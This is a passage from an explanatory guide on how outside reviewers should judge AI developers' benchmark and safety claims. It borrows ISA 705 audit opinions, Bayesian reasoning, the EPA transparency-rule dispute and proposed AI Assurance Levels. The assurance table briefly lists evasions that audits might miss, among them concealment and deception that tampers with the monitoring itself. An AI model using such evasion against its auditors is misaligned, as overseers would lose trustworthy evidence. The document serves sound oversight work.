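If A is real, the model can't do the hard tasks. If B is real, it can do most of them.

The score is 60% in both cases, so any analysis of the score alone must reach the same conclusion about both. "The model fails at hard tasks" is true in case A and false in case B, so no analysis of the score can establish whether it is true, even with a better formula or more computing power.

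Probabilities don't get around the problem. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A against B after seeing the score = odds before × (chance of the score under A / chance of the score under B)

Both datasets give exactly 60%, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A reviewer who thinks A is three times as likely as B, perhaps because most models do worse on hard tasks, already thought so before reading the score. The belief may be sensible, but the reviewer should present it as an assumption rather than a finding.

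From the published figures alone, a review can conclude only what is true of every dataset that fits them, such as the bounds from a reconstruction. In this example, it can conclude that the model failed four tasks and solved at least two easy ones. To conclude more, the reviewer needs another figure from the developer, evidence from elsewhere, or an assumption that readers are free to reject.

### The four audit opinions

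Financial auditors have the same problem when a company can't or won't show them some of its records, and they have standard wording for it. The international rules, ISA 705, appear in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, issued by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA. They are still in use, and Ireland's regulator, IAASA, published a revised national version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), in May.

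An auditor gives an unmodified opinion, often called a clean one, after getting enough evidence and finding no material misstatement in the accounts. Otherwise, the opinion depends on what went wrong and how far the effects could spread:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found misstatements | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

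Auditors give a qualified opinion when they approve the accounts except for a named problem. They give an adverse opinion when they conclude that the accounts are wrong as a whole, and a disclaimer when they have no opinion. A problem's effects are pervasive if they reach beyond specific items in the accounts, if they are limited to items that could make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or if they concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts.

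The bottom row of the table covers scope limitations, where the auditor needed evidence but could not get it. A fire may have destroyed the records, the company may have appointed the auditor too late to watch the stock count, or the managers may have refused access. None of these is a scope limitation if the auditor can get the evidence another way.

Two of the standard's model reports show how the size of a gap in the evidence affects the auditor's opinion. In both, the auditor couldn't get access to a business in which the company had invested. One investment was a foreign associate whose possible effect on the accounts was limited, so the auditor gave a qualified opinion. The other was a joint venture worth over 90% of the company's net assets, so the auditor disclaimed an opinion.

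Missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse opinion, because an auditor has to find misstatements before saying the accounts are wrong. If managers restrict access to evidence partway through an audit, the auditor asks them to lift the restriction, tells the people who oversee them, and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows, or else disclaims an opinion.

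The standard also requires auditors who qualify an opinion because evidence is missing to write "except for the possible effects of" the problem and explain why the evidence is missing. It rules out "subject to" as too weak and unclear. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still report any other problems that would have required a modified opinion.

### Writing an opinion on an AI evaluation

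An outside reviewer can't issue an audit opinion but can use the categories of one. Suppose the reviewer's conclusion covers the whole invented benchmark announcement, both the 72.4% score and the claim that the model can repair most software faults.

| What the reviewer learns | Opinion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The logs, the tasks and a large sample of transcripts contain no important errors | Unmodified | The evidence supports both statements |
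| The developer has lost the transcripts of 30 of the 181 successes | Qualified | If all 30 were false, the score would be 60%, which is lower but still more than half |
| The developer won't say how many attempts the model had | Disclaimer | The model may have failed most of its attempts |
| The logs show ten attempts at each task and success in 20% of them | Adverse | The model usually fails |

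A reviewer who had seen only public material might write:

> We reviewed this announcement using only public material. A score of 72.4% is possible on 250 tasks, since it equals 181 successes. We did not see the results for individual tasks. The developer has not said how many attempts the model had at each task, which tools it used, or how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks. If the model had ten attempts at each task, it may have succeeded in only 7% of its attempts. We therefore express no opinion on whether it can repair most software faults. We would reconsider if the developer showed that the model had one attempt at each task, used ordinary tools and worked on typical faults.

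Suppose the developer then opens its logs, lets the reviewer draw a random sample of transcripts, and shows the tasks to an independent engineer. The reviewer could replace the disclaimer with a qualified opinion:

> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of any tasks the developer dropped, the results support the claim that the model can repair most software faults. The logs show one attempt at each task, with ordinary tools. We read 62 of the 181 successful transcripts, chosen at random, and found no false successes. An engineer read all 250 tasks and judged them typical. We could not confirm that the benchmark always had 250 tasks, and our opinion would change if the developer had dropped 100 or more failed tasks.

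The figure of 100 allows for false successes that the sample could have missed. Although the sample of 62 contained none, there could be up to six among the rest, which would reduce the true number of successes to 175. That would be exactly half if the benchmark had started with 350 tasks.

The disclaimer only briefly mentions the one check that the announcement passed. Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Auditors generally can't describe other important audit matters either, since doing so might make the accounts look more credible than they are. Listing eight successful arithmetic checks above a disclaimer creates the same false impression.

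### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same opinion after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference in audits of leading AI developers. These differ from the levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, which concern the access given for a single evaluation.

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit could still miss |
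|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with some safeguards switched off; some internal information about that system | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems, abilities that need skilled elicitation |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of compute use and decisions; interviews across the company | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
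| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

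A higher level of assurance makes a conclusion more certain, not more favourable. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence and repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, so they can catch a developer that reported only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

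A review may not fit a single level. METR's assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its use of interviews and internal data, but it included no tests of the unreleased models, and even AAL-1 normally involves testing the system. Reviewers should therefore state what access they had, along with any level they assign. A review based only on public material doesn't reach AAL-1.

Reviewers also need to specify when their conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings and withdraw the findings when those assumptions stop being true. For the benchmark, the opinion should name the model version and lapse when the developer replaces that version.

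### Disregard or discount?

Readers may have to act on a claim even when the reviewer reports being unable to judge it. Some people would disregard any claim that outsiders can't check. Others would give it reduced weight, based on the author's track record and incentives and how well other evidence supports it.

The EPA, the US regulator in the Six Cities dispute, considered both approaches for a rule on studies of how the amount of a pollutant relates to its effects. The 2018 proposal required the data behind the most important studies to be public. A 2020 revision proposed either using only studies whose data were available to the public or to approved researchers, or giving those studies more weight, other things being equal. The final version, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), adopted the second option.

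The EPA argued that independent experts with access to the data could find errors, test other assumptions and hold the agency to account. It also argued that journals' own policies weren't enough, citing a study of 1,072 articles published after journals had adopted data-sharing rules. The share of articles with available data ranged from 0% to 83% across journals, with a mean of 35%. Some supporters preferred the stricter 2018 version because they thought privacy should not take priority over transparency.

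Opponents replied that a study can be sound even if its data must stay private. In *EPA Wipes Trump-Era Censored Science Rule from the Books*, EDF, the environmental group that led the lawsuit against the rule, objected that the rule would restrict the use of peer-reviewed medical research even when privacy law prevented researchers from releasing the data. Others pointed out that the data behind many older studies no longer exist. The Scientist's *EPA Plans Modifications to Controversial Transparency Proposal* reported that the heads of six major journals or journal families warned of a "catastrophe" if the EPA could reject foundational research on air and water quality. Some commenters also thought the rule would favour the industries the EPA regulates.

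The final rule addressed some of these objections. It listed nine factors for deciding how much weight to give a study with unavailable data, including the study's quality, the support from other evidence, and how much the EPA's conclusion depended on it. The head of the EPA could exempt a study for several reasons, including that a third party had already reanalysed the data, as in the Six Cities case. Without an exemption, the EPA "may still consider" the study but had to give it less weight. The word "may" arguably allowed the EPA to exclude a study altogether. Jones, in *A Federal Judge Ditches EPA’s Science Transparency Rule*, described the rule as allowing the EPA to ignore such studies or give them less weight.

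The rule lasted less than a month. The EPA had issued it under its power to manage its internal procedures, but on 27 January 2021 a federal court in Montana held that this power didn't cover the rule, because telling the agency how to weigh evidence affected outcomes, not just procedure. The EPA, by then under a new administration, asked the court to strike the rule down, and the court did so on 1 February. When the EPA formally removed the rule that May, it cited the lack of legal authority. The court did not decide whether discounting such studies is good science.

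A May 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science" raised the broader issue again, calling for federal decisions to use the most credible and reliable evidence available. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) describes how the agency is carrying out the order.

### Discounting an AI developer's claim

The EPA case doesn't apply directly to AI. Disregarding the Six Cities study would have removed evidence of harm, but an AI developer often withholds the records behind a reassuring claim about its own product, and could sometimes release the important part easily. If it refuses to publish even an anonymous list of passes and failures, a reader can reasonably give the score no weight. When there is a good reason for secrecy, it makes more sense to discount the claim than to ignore it, because ignoring it would throw away information.

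Suppose a reader would normally think a claim as likely to be true as false. Outsiders later checked 20 similar claims by the same developer, and 15 held up, so the reader might start at 75%. The developer is about to sell shares, so the reader might lower this to 60%. A second team then runs its own test, which would support the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Supportive results therefore multiply the odds by three:

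| Treatment of the developer's word | Chance that the claim is true | After the second team's support |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard it | 50% | 75% |
| Discount it for track record | 75% | 90% |
| Discount it for track record and incentives | 60% | 82% |

The starting figures are 25 points apart, but independent support reduces the difference to 15, so finding more evidence is usually a better use of a reviewer's time than refining the discount.

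The track record is probably the weakest of these inputs because it includes only claims that somebody managed to check, and a developer may be more careful with those than with claims nobody can test. The discount for incentives is largely guesswork. Incentives can also affect evaluators, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard on independence, lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

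Another argument for disregarding uncheckable claims is that giving them partial credit rewards secrecy. This is a good reason for a regulator, whose policy affects what companies disclose in future, but it matters less to a reader who has to make one decision now.

### Public evidence and private access

A reviewer can decide whether to discount a claim only if the claim is precise enough to be true or false. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are far too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants investigators to focus less on verifying existing claims and more on producing new evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible.

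Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who could be harmed by an AI catastrophe but have less to gain from faster progress than the companies' employees do. And it lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

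Cotra accepts that evaluators won't be able to publish everything. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra worked on, included a methods appendix but not its prompts or code. Readers still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to rely on the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Redactions left METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's article, well short of that standard. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about whether safety methods work, and weaker for evidence that would help other developers build more powerful models.

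Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need the same access as employees, and that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

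*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' new access to AI companies produces useful results. Deep access makes a good test possible, but readers learn nothing about a company's models from an announcement that an evaluator spent three months inside the company. The announcement becomes useful when the evaluator says which records it examined, what result would have counted against the company, and what it found.

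### Errors that reviewers make

Withholding data can be evidence of fault, but it isn't proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how often developers with nothing to hide also withhold data. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have poor results on hard tasks, and 18 of those 20 withhold those results. If 56 of the other 80 also withhold theirs, a developer that does so has a 24% chance of having poor results (18 of 74), barely above the 20% for all developers. If only 8 of the other 80 withhold theirs, the chance is 69% (18 of 26). Similarly, under ISA 705, limits that managers impose on an audit may affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud, but they aren't a finding of fraud.

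A review can't conclude that a company ignored a finding just because it published no response, since the company may have fixed the problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). The paper avoids claiming that companies ignored these findings by limiting its conclusion to "available information" and "public evidence".

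Reviewers also quote reconstructions as facts. In an earlier example, the model solved an estimated 30% of the hard tasks, with a possible range of 26% to 34%. If the reviewer writes "the model solved 30% of hard tasks", a forecaster may copy the figure as if it were a measurement. A caveat in an appendix won't be copied along with the number. It is safer to put the range and the word "estimated" in the same sentence as the figure, and to publish the calculation so that others can correct it when better data appear.

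"No problems found" means little unless the reviewer also says what they checked. If a reviewer reads ten random transcripts from the 181 successes and finds nothing wrong, as many as a quarter of the successes could still be false at 95% confidence. That would lower the score from 72% to about 54%. Readers can work this out if the reviewer writes "We read ten of the 181 transcripts and found no false successes." The reviewer should also name the problems the search could not have detected, such as dropped tasks.
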